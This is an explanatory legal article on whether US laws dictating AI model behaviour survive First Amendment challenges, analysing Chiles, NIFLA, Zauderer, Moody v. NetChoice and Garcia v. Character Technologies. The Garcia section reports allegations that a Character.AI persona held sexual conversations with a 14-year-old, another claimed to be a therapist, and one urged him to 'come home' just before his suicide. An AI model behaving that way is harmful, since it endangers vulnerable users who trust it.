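# Whether legal mandates on AI model behaviour survive free speech challenges

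## Free speech rules that a law on AI models has to meet

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", but courts have never read it as a ban on every law that affects speech. Over more than eighty years, the Supreme Court has developed tests for which speech laws are constitutional, and judges now apply them to laws about artificial intelligence. Many of these laws are mandates on model behaviour, which require a developer (the company that trains an AI model or offers it to the public) to make its model refuse, disclose, label or change something, or to publish information about the model. Developers and users have challenged several of these mandates in court, and the result often depends on which test the judge chooses.

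Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has taken antidepressants for a year, feels fine, and wants to know whether she can stop. A legislature worried about bad medical advice could order the model to refuse the question. It could let the model answer but require a notice, such as "this answer was written by AI", or dictate part of the answer, such as a warning never to stop without seeing a doctor. Or it could leave the answer unregulated and require the developer to publish how it trained and tested the model on medical questions. These mandates share an aim but raise different constitutional problems. An order to refuse suppresses an answer. A required notice or warning adds words the developer did not choose, and a publication requirement compels the developer itself to speak to the public.

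### Whose speech the law touches

The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, explains that, with few exceptions, the Free Speech Clause restricts only governments. A developer that chooses to stop its model from answering medical questions therefore violates no one's First Amendment rights, but a state order requiring the same refusal raises a constitutional question. This is true even if the order is not a statute, because the clause also forbids officials to coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech.

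A free speech challenge needs someone whose rights the law infringes, and lawyers have proposed the developer, the user and the model. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues for the developer. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites whose message she rejected, because the sites would be her own "pure speech". Özden sees a parallel in how Anthropic trains its Claude models to hold values that its employees set out in a written constitution. The parallel is weakened by the fact that the designer would have composed every page herself, whereas no one at Anthropic reads Claude's answers before users do. A developer can reply that it exercises editorial discretion, the protected choice of what to include and leave out. However, the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024)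 did not settle how far that protection covers choices that an algorithm makes.

A claim on the user's behalf avoids this difficulty. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, relies partly on the public's right to receive information, which does not depend on who or what composed the answer. Users also speak through models when they have one draft a letter or a campaign leaflet. Courts have not yet settled whether a model's output is speech at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first judge to face the question was "not prepared" at an early stage to hold that it is. Lyons (2026), who recounts the ruling in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks that many outputs plainly are speech.

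Few lawyers argue that a model has speech rights of its own, since it is not a legal person. Some scholars go further and argue that its output is nobody's speech, because a model has no intent behind its words. If courts agreed, a state could regulate chatbot answers much as it regulates car brakes, and would need to show only a rational basis for the law, the weakest standard of constitutional review.

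### Speech or conduct

A government that wants to avoid First Amendment review usually argues that it regulates conduct. The leading case is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War and was convicted under a federal law against destroying the cards. The Court upheld his conviction, and its reasoning became the test for laws that regulate conduct and restrict expression only incidentally. Such a law is valid if the government has the constitutional power to enact it, it furthers an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it restricts expression no more than that interest requires. The draft card law met the test because Congress wanted the cards intact to run the draft, regardless of what burning one expressed.

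Colorado tried a similar defence and lost at the Supreme Court in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, argued that the law dictated what she could say to clients. Colorado answered that the law regulated conduct because therapy is a treatment. Eight justices disagreed because all Chiles does is speak. Justice Gorsuch's opinion allows the conduct argument in two situations. A law may restrict speech that is integral to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag.

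A law requiring AI developers to protect their servers from thieves mainly regulates conduct and has only a slight effect on anyone's speech. An order that a model refuse the antidepressant question is harder to treat as a conduct rule, because an official has to read the model's answer to tell whether it complied. After *Chiles*, calling that answer an unlicensed medical service does little to help a state defend the order, at least once a court accepts that the answer is somebody's speech.

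### Content, viewpoint and compelled words

A rule is content-based if it applies because of the speech's topic or message. A rule that favours one opinion over another is viewpoint-based, and judges sometimes strike such rules down without applying any further test. Courts uphold content-neutral rules more readily. New York City could limit the volume of concerts at a park bandshell because the limit applied to every kind of music. A law that made every chatbot pause after three hours, whatever the topic, would probably also count as content-neutral.

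The difference between content and viewpoint decided *Chiles*. Colorado let counsellors support a client's gender transition or affirm his sexual orientation, but forbade them to help a client who wanted to change his sexual orientation or gender identity. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed that this was viewpoint discrimination, but wrote separately that a content-based, viewpoint-neutral law on what doctors and counsellors say would pose "a different and more difficult question". She noted that medical regulation almost always refers to the content of speech, and often carries no risk that the state is censoring ideas it dislikes. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, would have upheld Colorado's law as ordinary regulation of medical care.

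A law that forbade the chatbot to encourage patients to stop their medication, but let it encourage them to continue, would look viewpoint-based even if most psychiatrists agreed with the state. A law that barred the chatbot from discussing the subject at all would suppress more speech, yet it might be easier to defend under Kagan's approach.

Courts apply a separate line of cases to laws that force people to speak. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory flag salute in the state's schools, which had expelled the children of Jehovah's Witnesses for refusing it. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court protected a New Hampshire driver who had covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his number plate, because the state could not use his car to display its own message. Both cases concerned ideology, and a notice that a machine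 wrote an answer is very different from a pledge of allegiance.

The Court went further in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. According to the legal database Justia, the case concerned two notices that California required from centres that counsel pregnant women, many of which oppose abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that California had not licensed them. The Court held that the notice for licensed clinics was content-based because it required "a particular message", and that it probably violated the First Amendment. Companies now cite *NIFLA* against disclosure rules that have nothing to do with abortion. Under its reasoning, any rule that prescribes words prescribes content, so compelled speech faces the strictest test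 unless the government can show that an exception applies.

### Speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected

Some kinds of speech fall outside this protection for historical reasons, and a government can usually punish them. Among them are:

- incitement, which the Court in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) confined to speech that aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it;
- fraud and defamation;
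- obscenity, and sexual abuse material that depicts real children;
- "fighting words", meaning insults likely to provoke a violent reaction on the spot;
- speech integral to a crime, such as an offer of contraband.

Speech in these categories stays unprotected when a model produces the words or images, as AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* points out. A mandate is therefore most likely to survive a free speech challenge when it requires a model to refuse exactly what the law already forbids.

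Most of the AI output that worries legislators falls outside the established categories of unprotected speech. Advice to stop taking antidepressants may be wrong and dangerous, but it is neither fraud nor incitement. False speech is not in itself an unprotected category, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court threw out a conviction for lying about a military medal. The justices are also reluctant to add categories. In *Chiles*, Colorado argued that states had always been free to punish "substandard care", and cited licensing, informed-consent and malpractice laws, but the Court refused to merge these separate traditions into one new category. It did observe that malpractice claims leave room for speech because they require proof of an injury caused by a breach of duty. This reasoning may favour laws that make developers pay for harm afterwards over laws that dictate a model's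 answers in advance, although Gorsuch did not mention AI.

A law aimed at unprotected speech can still fail if it also covers protected speech or targets particular ideas. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors, because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made by abusing real children. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), it held that a city could not single out certain fighting words for the ideas they expressed. By the same reasoning, a state could not make models refuse only those defamatory claims that hurt the governing party.

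### Three tests and one notice

When the First Amendment protects the speech a law regulates, the outcome depends on the level of scrutiny. Content-based rules get strict scrutiny by default. Commercial speech, meaning advertising and similar speech, gets an intermediate level that comes from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned all promotional advertising by an electric utility to save energy. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it, but found the ban too broad because it also covered advertisements for devices that would have used less power.

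The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer, who practised in Ohio, sought clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio reprimand him for the omission. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in keeping facts from them. Ohio's disclosure requirement made Zauderer add information without preventing him from saying anything.

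| Test | Where courts apply it | What the rule must satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules, including most compelled speech | "Narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", with no less restrictive means available |
| *Central Hudson* | Limits on lawful, non-misleading commercial speech, and some compelled disclosures | It "directly advances" a "substantial" interest and is "not more extensive than necessary" |
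| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" | "Reasonably related" to preventing deception, and not "unjustified or unduly burdensome" |

A law requiring every chatbot answer to carry the line "this answer was written by AI" has several points in its favour under *Zauderer*. The line is short and normally true, describes the developer's own product, and takes no side in a political dispute. Where a company gives its customer-service bot a human name, the risk of deception is about as obvious as it was in the lawyer's advertisement in *Zauderer*, where the Court did not require Ohio to prove the risk with a survey.

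The AI notice could still fail under *NIFLA*. The notice for unlicensed clinics was also short and factual, yet the Court held that it failed even under *Zauderer*. California had offered only hypothetical harms, a point stressed by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the rules on type size and languages threatened to drown out the clinics' own message. Justice Thomas gave the example of a billboard reading "Choose Life" that would have to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as thirteen languages. An AI notice that filled half a phone screen, or that a voice assistant had to repeat before every reply, would invite the same objection. A notice that had to stay on a wedding toast after the user had rewritten most of it would also be open to challenge, because "written by AI" would no longer be purely factual.

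The *Central Hudson* test would require more evidence. The state would have to show that people mistake chatbots for humans and that the disclosure corrects the mistake. This would be hard to show for someone who has just opened an app that advertises itself as an AI. The rule need only be a reasonable fit for its aim, but judges do count it against a state if it has ignored obvious, less burdensome options, such as a single notice at the start of a conversation. A law limited to settings where confusion is likely would probably pass, but one covering every answer everywhere might not.

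A blanket notice requirement would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. The state would have to show a compelling interest and prove that the problem exists, and it would lose if a less restrictive measure could achieve the same goal. For example, the state could prosecute fraud, fund its own publicity campaign, or require the notice only from bots that pose as people.

The same six words can therefore be upheld or struck down depending on whether a judge sees them as a product label or as an intrusion into someone's speech. The answer about antidepressants proposes no sale, which helps a developer argue that it is not commercial speech. A state would reply that the notice describes a product, whatever the answer is about. FIRE (2026), a free speech organisation, treats mandatory labels on lawful AI-generated expression as compelled speech and says they turn developers and users into mouthpieces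 for the government. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, find the law unsettled on what counts as commercial speech and on whether *Zauderer* applies beyond misleading advertising, a dispute that is now part of the litigation over California's training-data law.

### How a challenge reaches a judge

A facial challenge asks the court to hold a law invalid in general, while an as-applied challenge attacks only its use against a particular party. Chiles brought an as-applied challenge. She accepted that Colorado could ban electric shocks and other physical methods, and objected only to the law's effect on talk therapy. The Supreme Court disfavours facial challenges because they make judges guess at uses of the law that may never occur. In *Moody*, it told lower courts hearing them to consider the full range of activities that a law covers. That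 is difficult with AI statutes, some of which define "AI system" broadly enough to include chatbots, image generators and software that screens loan applications. A developer that loses a facial challenge can still bring an as-applied one later.

In free speech cases, a court can also strike down a law on its face for overbreadth if the challenger shows that it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) because the ban could have covered hunting videos. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration after reading the words narrowly, so that they reached little beyond conduct and speech integral to crime. A loosely worded AI law might likewise survive if a court were willing to read it narrowly.

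A law can also be challenged as vague if people cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it as they please. Cincinnati made it a crime for people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by, and the Supreme Court found that this set no standard at all. A statute ordering models to refuse "harmful" health advice would have a similar problem. A cautious developer would have its model refuse far more than the legislature intended, including accurate information about side effects. Because of this chilling effect, judges take vagueness more seriously when a law affects speech, though they are somewhat more forgiving when the penalty is a civil fine. Laws that require official permission before anyone may speak can also be challenged as prior restraints, but courts do not treat every licensing scheme as censorship.

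Lawsuits take years, so challengers usually begin by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. In speech cases the decision depends mostly on the likelihood of winning, because courts regard even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm.

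A judge who denies a preliminary injunction has decided only that the challenger has not yet shown enough to suspend the law. The evidence may be thin, or the judge may have picked the wrong test. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a request from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to suspend California's training-data law. He thought it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he wrote that xAI might still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as Sokhansanj and Arnold report. Higher courts can also reverse a denial. The clinics in *NIFLA* lost in two courts before the Supreme Court ruled for them. Chiles was denied an injunction in 2022 and again in 2024, while Colorado's law remained in force. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for her, holding that the lower courts had applied too weak a test, and sent the case back.

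## Moody v. NetChoice: whether choosing output by algorithm is protected

The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) also began with requests for preliminary injunctions. Politicians in Florida and Texas accused social media companies of silencing conservatives, and in 2021 both states passed laws limiting how the largest platforms could moderate and rank users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued to block both laws. AI developers now cite the case because they too rely on software to decide what each user sees.

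Florida's law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates, from removing a news outlet's work because of its content, and from applying their own rules inconsistently. A platform that took down a post had seven days to send the user a "thorough rationale", and users could sue for up to $100,000 per violation. The Texas law was broader. Platforms with over 50 million monthly users could not block, remove, demote or "de-boost" a user's expression because of its viewpoint. Texas's lawyer told the justices that a platform could still delete every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not delete only the posts that supported the group.

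Judges in both states suspended the laws before they took effect, and the appeals courts then disagreed with each other. The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, kept most of the injunction in place because it saw moderation as editorial judgement. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled that moderation is "not speech". In July 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out both rulings, for a reason neither appeals court had focused on.

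### Newspapers, parades and shopping malls

Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, treated the Texas law as posing the old question of when the government may make one party carry another's words. She answered that such an order raises a First Amendment problem only if the party is "engaged in its own expressive activity" and the unwanted words would alter or disrupt that activity.

Justice Kagan began with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Court struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from political candidates whose records they had attacked. The Court had some sympathy with the complaint that a few media empires were manipulating public opinion, but held that choosing what to print is the editor's function. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers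 of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. The organisers let in almost everyone else and had no single message, but the Court considered it enough that they had rejected one message they disliked. This helped the platforms, which also publish nearly everything.

The states also had precedents to cite. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the Court let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it let Congress require law schools to host military recruiters. Kagan distinguished both cases because the mall owner had not claimed to be expressing anything and the schools "are not speaking when they host interviews".

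Texas also relied on *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, which the Court decided in 1994 and 1997. Federal rules made cable companies give some of their channels to local broadcast stations. The Court agreed that cable companies exercise editorial discretion when they choose channels, but it upheld the rules because the government wanted to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable. Texas, by contrast, openly wanted to change the mix of opinions on the platforms, and Kagan wrote that this aim would fail even intermediate scrutiny. *Turner* matters for AI because it shows that a company can exercise editorial discretion and still lose. For example, a rule that stopped a dominant chatbot from hiding its competitors' services might survive if the state's concern really was competition.

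Applying these cases, the majority found that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they use their content rules to build their main feeds. Both companies publish long lists of the kinds of posts they disfavour and write algorithms to demote or remove them. Facebook took down more than 25 million pieces of "hate speech content" in a single quarter of 2021. The majority gave no weight to the fact that the companies leave almost everything else up, or that nobody would think Facebook agrees with a particular post.

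### What the justices left open

The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the Florida and Texas laws were constitutional. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, but the lower courts had looked only at the best-known feeds, not at everything the laws might regulate. The justices wondered whether the laws also governed how Gmail filters messages, how Etsy displays reviews or how Uber runs. Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024) noted in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* that the orders blocking the two laws stayed in force. In *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, Goldman (2024) expected further appeals and no final answer for years.

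Justice Kagan included the discussion of feeds to keep the Fifth Circuit from repeating its mistakes. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, dismissed it as "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that lower courts need not follow. Barthold, who works for the think tank TechFreedom, concedes that the ruling did not strictly depend on it, but points out that a majority wrote it to steer the lower courts. A judge who ignored it would risk reversal. Only five justices joined the whole opinion, since Justice Jackson accepted its account of the precedents but not how it applied them to Facebook and YouTube.

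In a footnote to the majority opinion, Kagan observed that the two companies' rules are "user-agnostic", so they disfavour Nazi posts even for users who would enjoy them. She said the Court was not ruling on feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". EFF, a digital rights group, reads the opinion as protecting a site that personalises posts under its own guidelines, and as leaving open whether a site that follows only user behaviour has the same right.

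Justice Barrett, whose vote the majority needed, joined the opinion in full but wrote separately about its possible limits. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she thought the First Amendment protects that choice even when no person is involved in most of the deletions. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. She also considered a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove "hateful" content. She asked, without answering, whether a human being has chosen to exclude anything if a large language model works out what is hateful.

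Alito's doubts went further. He accepted that the editors of the *Oxford Book of English Poetry* express a view through the poems they choose, but thought that a neighbour who compiles a directory of everyone's contact details does not. In his view, a company that objects to carrying speech must generally show that it exercises discretion in choosing and presenting content, that the compilation makes some collective point, and that the unwanted speech would affect its message. He calculated that Facebook and YouTube each produce about 1.3 billion times as much data every day as an issue of the *New York Times* contains, and he found it hard to imagine a shared message in that much content. He also asked whether decisions by AI are as expressive as human ones when even the programmers do not understand them. Counting Barrett, four of the nine justices had raised the issue of AI without resolving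 it.

### Addictive feeds in the Ninth Circuit

A 2024 California law on children's social media use, SB 976, soon raised the question Kagan had left open. It generally forbids platforms to use information about a minor to choose which posts to show them, unless a parent consents. It also hides like counts from minors, makes their accounts private by default and, from January 2027, requires platforms to check users' ages. NetChoice sued again. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) wrote for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and the panel ruled mostly for the state.

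Nelson described a spectrum on which an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. One that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". He cited Kagan's footnote for the second point, although she had only declined to decide it. He did not need to place any particular feed on the spectrum, because NetChoice had named six affected platforms but explained how only three of them worked, and the panel held that it could not sue over the feeds on its members' behalf without their participation. The facial challenge failed too, because the court had no evidence about how the law would affect the many other sites it might cover, such as ESPN, chess.com and Airbnb. Nelson admitted that current doctrine might make it "unrealistic" to expect that evidence from any challenger.

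NetChoice did win on the rule about "likes". California let platforms show teenagers a post but not how many likes it had. Nelson treated this as a content-based rule and held that it failed strict scrutiny because the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The facial challenge succeeded because the rule affected every covered site in the same way, however its algorithm worked. By the same reasoning, a law that barred every chatbot from making one particular statement would be easier to attack on its face than a law about how models select or generate their answers.

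NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025), which asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to take up the case, argued that the panel had narrowed *Moody* without giving courts a workable test. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed briefs on California's side, defends a line close to Nelson's. Its *Amicus Briefs* accept that a company is probably expressing itself when it demotes racist posts under its own guidelines, but not when it tracks users and shows them whatever kept similar people watching. Most feeds do both, as Kagan's description of Facebook and YouTube makes clear, which gives NetChoice's complaint some force. Nelson offered no guidance on AI, which he called a "doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

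### Training a model as a form of editing

AI companies and their allies argue that developers belong at the protected end of the spectrum. NetChoice maintains that every stage of AI development involves editorial judgements that the First Amendment protects. In the Cato Institute article *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2026) compares a developer to a newspaper's editorial board, and calls choosing training data, weighting it and restricting the model "functionally identical" to deciding which guest articles to run. Barthold makes this argument in the most detail. However, the stages of development differ enough that a court might accept the comparison for some and reject it for others.

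A model learns which words tend to follow which from its training data, a vast body of text, and Barthold argues that its answers will tend to echo the outlook of that text. He gives the example of Chinese developers, who train models on material that the Communist Party has vetted. Picking texts for their opinions looks like picking articles for an opinion page, except that a chatbot's users never see the texts. Alito's test refers to discretion in the "selection and presentation" of content, and choosing training data involves only selection. Some of that selection, such as deleting duplicate pages, also has nothing to do with anyone's views.

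The comparison is stronger for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on examples or ratings so that it favours some kinds of answer over others. Barthold quotes OpenAI's statement that at every stage it works to "imbue" its models with its principles, policies and human values. Facebook did something similar when it wrote content rules and built algorithms to enforce them. The developer's case is weaker if the ratings come from ordinary users and reward whatever they liked. The model would then be learning to give people what they appear to want, and Kagan's footnote left undecided whether algorithms that do this are protected.

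A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, is the closest equivalent to an editor's memo. An instruction to present both sides of the abortion debate is a decision about how to treat a public issue, and a judge can read it. An instruction to avoid "hateful" answers is very close to Barrett's hypothetical, because the model has to work out what the word covers. If another business builds a product on the model and writes the system prompt itself, the editorial choice may belong to that business rather than the developer.

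Refusal rules can be more specific. If a company's staff decide that its model must not explain how to make a nerve agent, and the model declines, the software has carried out their decision, as in Barrett's easy case. A state order to answer anyway would be roughly like the Florida law in *Tornillo*, which required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized.

An order to refuse fits these precedents less well, because they mostly protected editors and organisers from having to include something. But Kagan wrote more broadly that courts must review government efforts "to alter an edited compilation", and Alito noted that forcing editors to drop a poem could also change their message. A developer would still have to show that it wants its model to give the forbidden answer. If its own policy already rules the answer out and the model gives it by mistake, a law against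 that answer does not override an editorial choice. The developer's better argument would be that it can comply only by also blocking lawful answers it wants to give.

### An answer that nobody chose

In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. Barthold thinks the resulting scandal shows that people see a developer's opinions in its model's output, and he notes that Google promptly made different choices. The episode also shows the limits of a developer's control, because Google could influence the general pattern of Gemini's images but presumably never meant to publish these.

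Unlike a newspaper editor, a developer does not read the words before they go out, and nobody could have predicted them, because the model writes a new answer each time. Critics of AI speech rights conclude that no human made the kind of choice Justice Barrett was looking for, and the first judge to consider a chatbot's output took her question seriously.

Developers can reply that nobody at Facebook foresees what will appear in a particular user's feed, and that the *Moody* majority did not require anyone to. The majority treated the overall mix of posts as the expression, which reflects the platform's decisions about what to remove, label and demote. On this view, a developer need only show that its policies shape its model's answers in general. The argument is weaker for chatbots because no person may have written or approved a given answer. People wrote the posts on Facebook, so no one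 doubted that the feed contained speech.

Barthold argues that courts could never measure how much human choice is enough. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves, and an editor might run an article on a gut feeling or a coin toss. Barthold would ask only whether a human choice exists "somewhere along the chain" and whether the end product is expressive. The first two examples are weaker, since Pollock could inspect the finished canvas and every library book has an author. The coin toss is harder to answer, because it would be strange for a newspaper to lose its protection over how an editor chose an article. Barthold also reads *Hurley* to mean that the parade organisers would have had First Amendment protection even if they had excluded nobody. Kagan did not go that far, but a developer with refusal rules does exclude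 some content, so it does not need this broader reading.

John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn, whose essay "The Post-human First Amendment" Barthold criticises, would use Barrett's question to deny speech rights to AI companies and to business corporations generally. Barrett gives them little support on corporations, since she wrote in *Moody* that corporations have First Amendment rights because they are made up of human beings who have them. Barthold objects that judges have treated her questions as conclusions, citing the SB 976 ruling, the first chatbot decision and a North Carolina case against TikTok. This is only partly fair to Nelson's SB 976 ruling, in which he leaned against protecting feeds that follow user behaviour but ruled against NetChoice for lack of evidence.

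After that ruling, an AI company that wants to be treated as an editor would do better to sue in its own name and show the court which of its choices a law overrides. The best evidence would be its system prompts, fine-tuning guidelines and refusal policies, some of which companies prefer to keep private. In *Moody*, NetChoice objected that explaining how its members moderate posts would help malicious users and expose trade secrets. Alito was unconvinced and suggested that the companies could file sensitive material under seal.

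## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot's output is speech

In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies, blaming its app Character.AI, on which people talk to invented personalities, for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company relied on its users' right to receive what a chatbot writes, whereas the platforms in *Moody* had defended their own right to decide what users see. Garcia's case led to the first ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

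In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled before either side had produced evidence, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. According to those allegations, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children of twelve. He talked mostly to "Characters" from *Game of Thrones*, had sexual conversations with some of them, and felt he had fallen in love with one that played Daenerys Targaryen. Another Character described itself as a licensed therapist. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the school basketball team. His real therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media.

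In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Days later he found it and asked the Daenerys Character what it would say if he could come home right then. It urged him to come home, and he killed himself moments later. The Character's reply did not mention death, so a court would have struggled to call it incitement even if a person had typed it.

Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, for making a defective product, negligence, failing to warn families and deceptive trade practices. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and their former employer, Google. Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot that the two men built there, citing its safety policies. It later supplied computing power to their company and paid $2.7 billion to license its technology.

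### Why a damages award is government action

The First Amendment restrains governments, but Garcia was a private citizen seeking compensation. The Supreme Court had considered whether it applies to private lawsuits in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that got some details wrong about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. Alabama's highest court saw no constitutional issue because the lawsuit was private. The Supreme Court reversed because Alabama's courts had enforced a state rule of law, and ordering a newspaper to pay a plaintiff is a use of state power, just as fining it is. Newspapers also had more reason to fear the award, which was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel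 statute.

A verdict against a chatbot company could have a similar effect. If juries award millions because a model discussed suicide with a teenager, developers will restrict what their models say on the subject. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* points out that Garcia also sought a court order to change how the Characters worked. She was therefore asking a judge to impose a mandate on model behaviour that no legislature had passed.

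Even under *Sullivan*, public officials can win libel damages if the publisher knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Court also let a man sue two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone, not just the press. Garcia could argue the same about product liability law.

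*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) shows the limits of that argument. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near a marine's funeral with signs celebrating the deaths of American soldiers, and a jury awarded his father millions of dollars for emotional distress. The law on emotional distress applies to everyone too, but the Court threw out the award because the jury had punished the church for its message on public issues. In a case like *Garcia*, the two sides will therefore dispute whether the plaintiff objects to the chatbot's words or to how the company built the app.

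Courts had sided with the media in most earlier cases of this type. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne, whose songs include "Suicide Solution". A Kentucky mother lost a similar suit against the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons. Character Technologies cited this line of cases and told the judge that "the medium makes no difference", as Courthouse News reported. Garcia replied that the First Amendment does not cover a program's predictive text, and that output this harmful would be unprotected even if it were speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

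### What Judge Conway decided

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted the first part of Character Technologies' argument, that it could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. People cannot usually rely on someone else's constitutional rights in court, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), it let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher buying age for men than for women, and Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position. In a footnote, she rejected the idea that the chatbot had rights of its own, citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which an appeals court had said the same about a talking cat named Blackie.

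The company still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway wrote that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had compared the app to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, without explaining what they have in common. This was partly a failure of advocacy. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Character.AI also has characters and dialogue, and its users write much of the story.

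Conway then found Character.AI's output closer to an example in Justice Barrett's *Moody* concurrence, in which a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. That comparison would help a judge decide whether Character Technologies itself was speaking, but the company was relying on its readers' rights. The weakest point in Conway's ruling is that she did not explain why a reader's right should depend on a human choice behind the words.

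She concluded only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News overstated this, reporting that she had said language models are not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, drew attention to the qualifier. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised her for leaving open the possibility that chatbot output is not speech.

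The company could not appeal immediately as of right because Conway had only refused to dismiss the case, according to FIRE's summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In June 2025, FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an early review and warned that civil liability can threaten speech as regulation does. The parties settled before any appeals court reviewed her order. According to ABC 17 News, a filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive but need not follow it.

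### The right to receive speech

Some Supreme Court cases on listeners' rights protected readers even when the source had a doubtful claim to free speech or none at all. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who was due to receive a copy of the *Peking Review*, had sued. The Court relied on his rights as the addressee and reasoned that many people would be afraid to ask the government for communist literature. Justice Brennan noted that it was unclear whether a foreign government's propaganda had any protection of its own.

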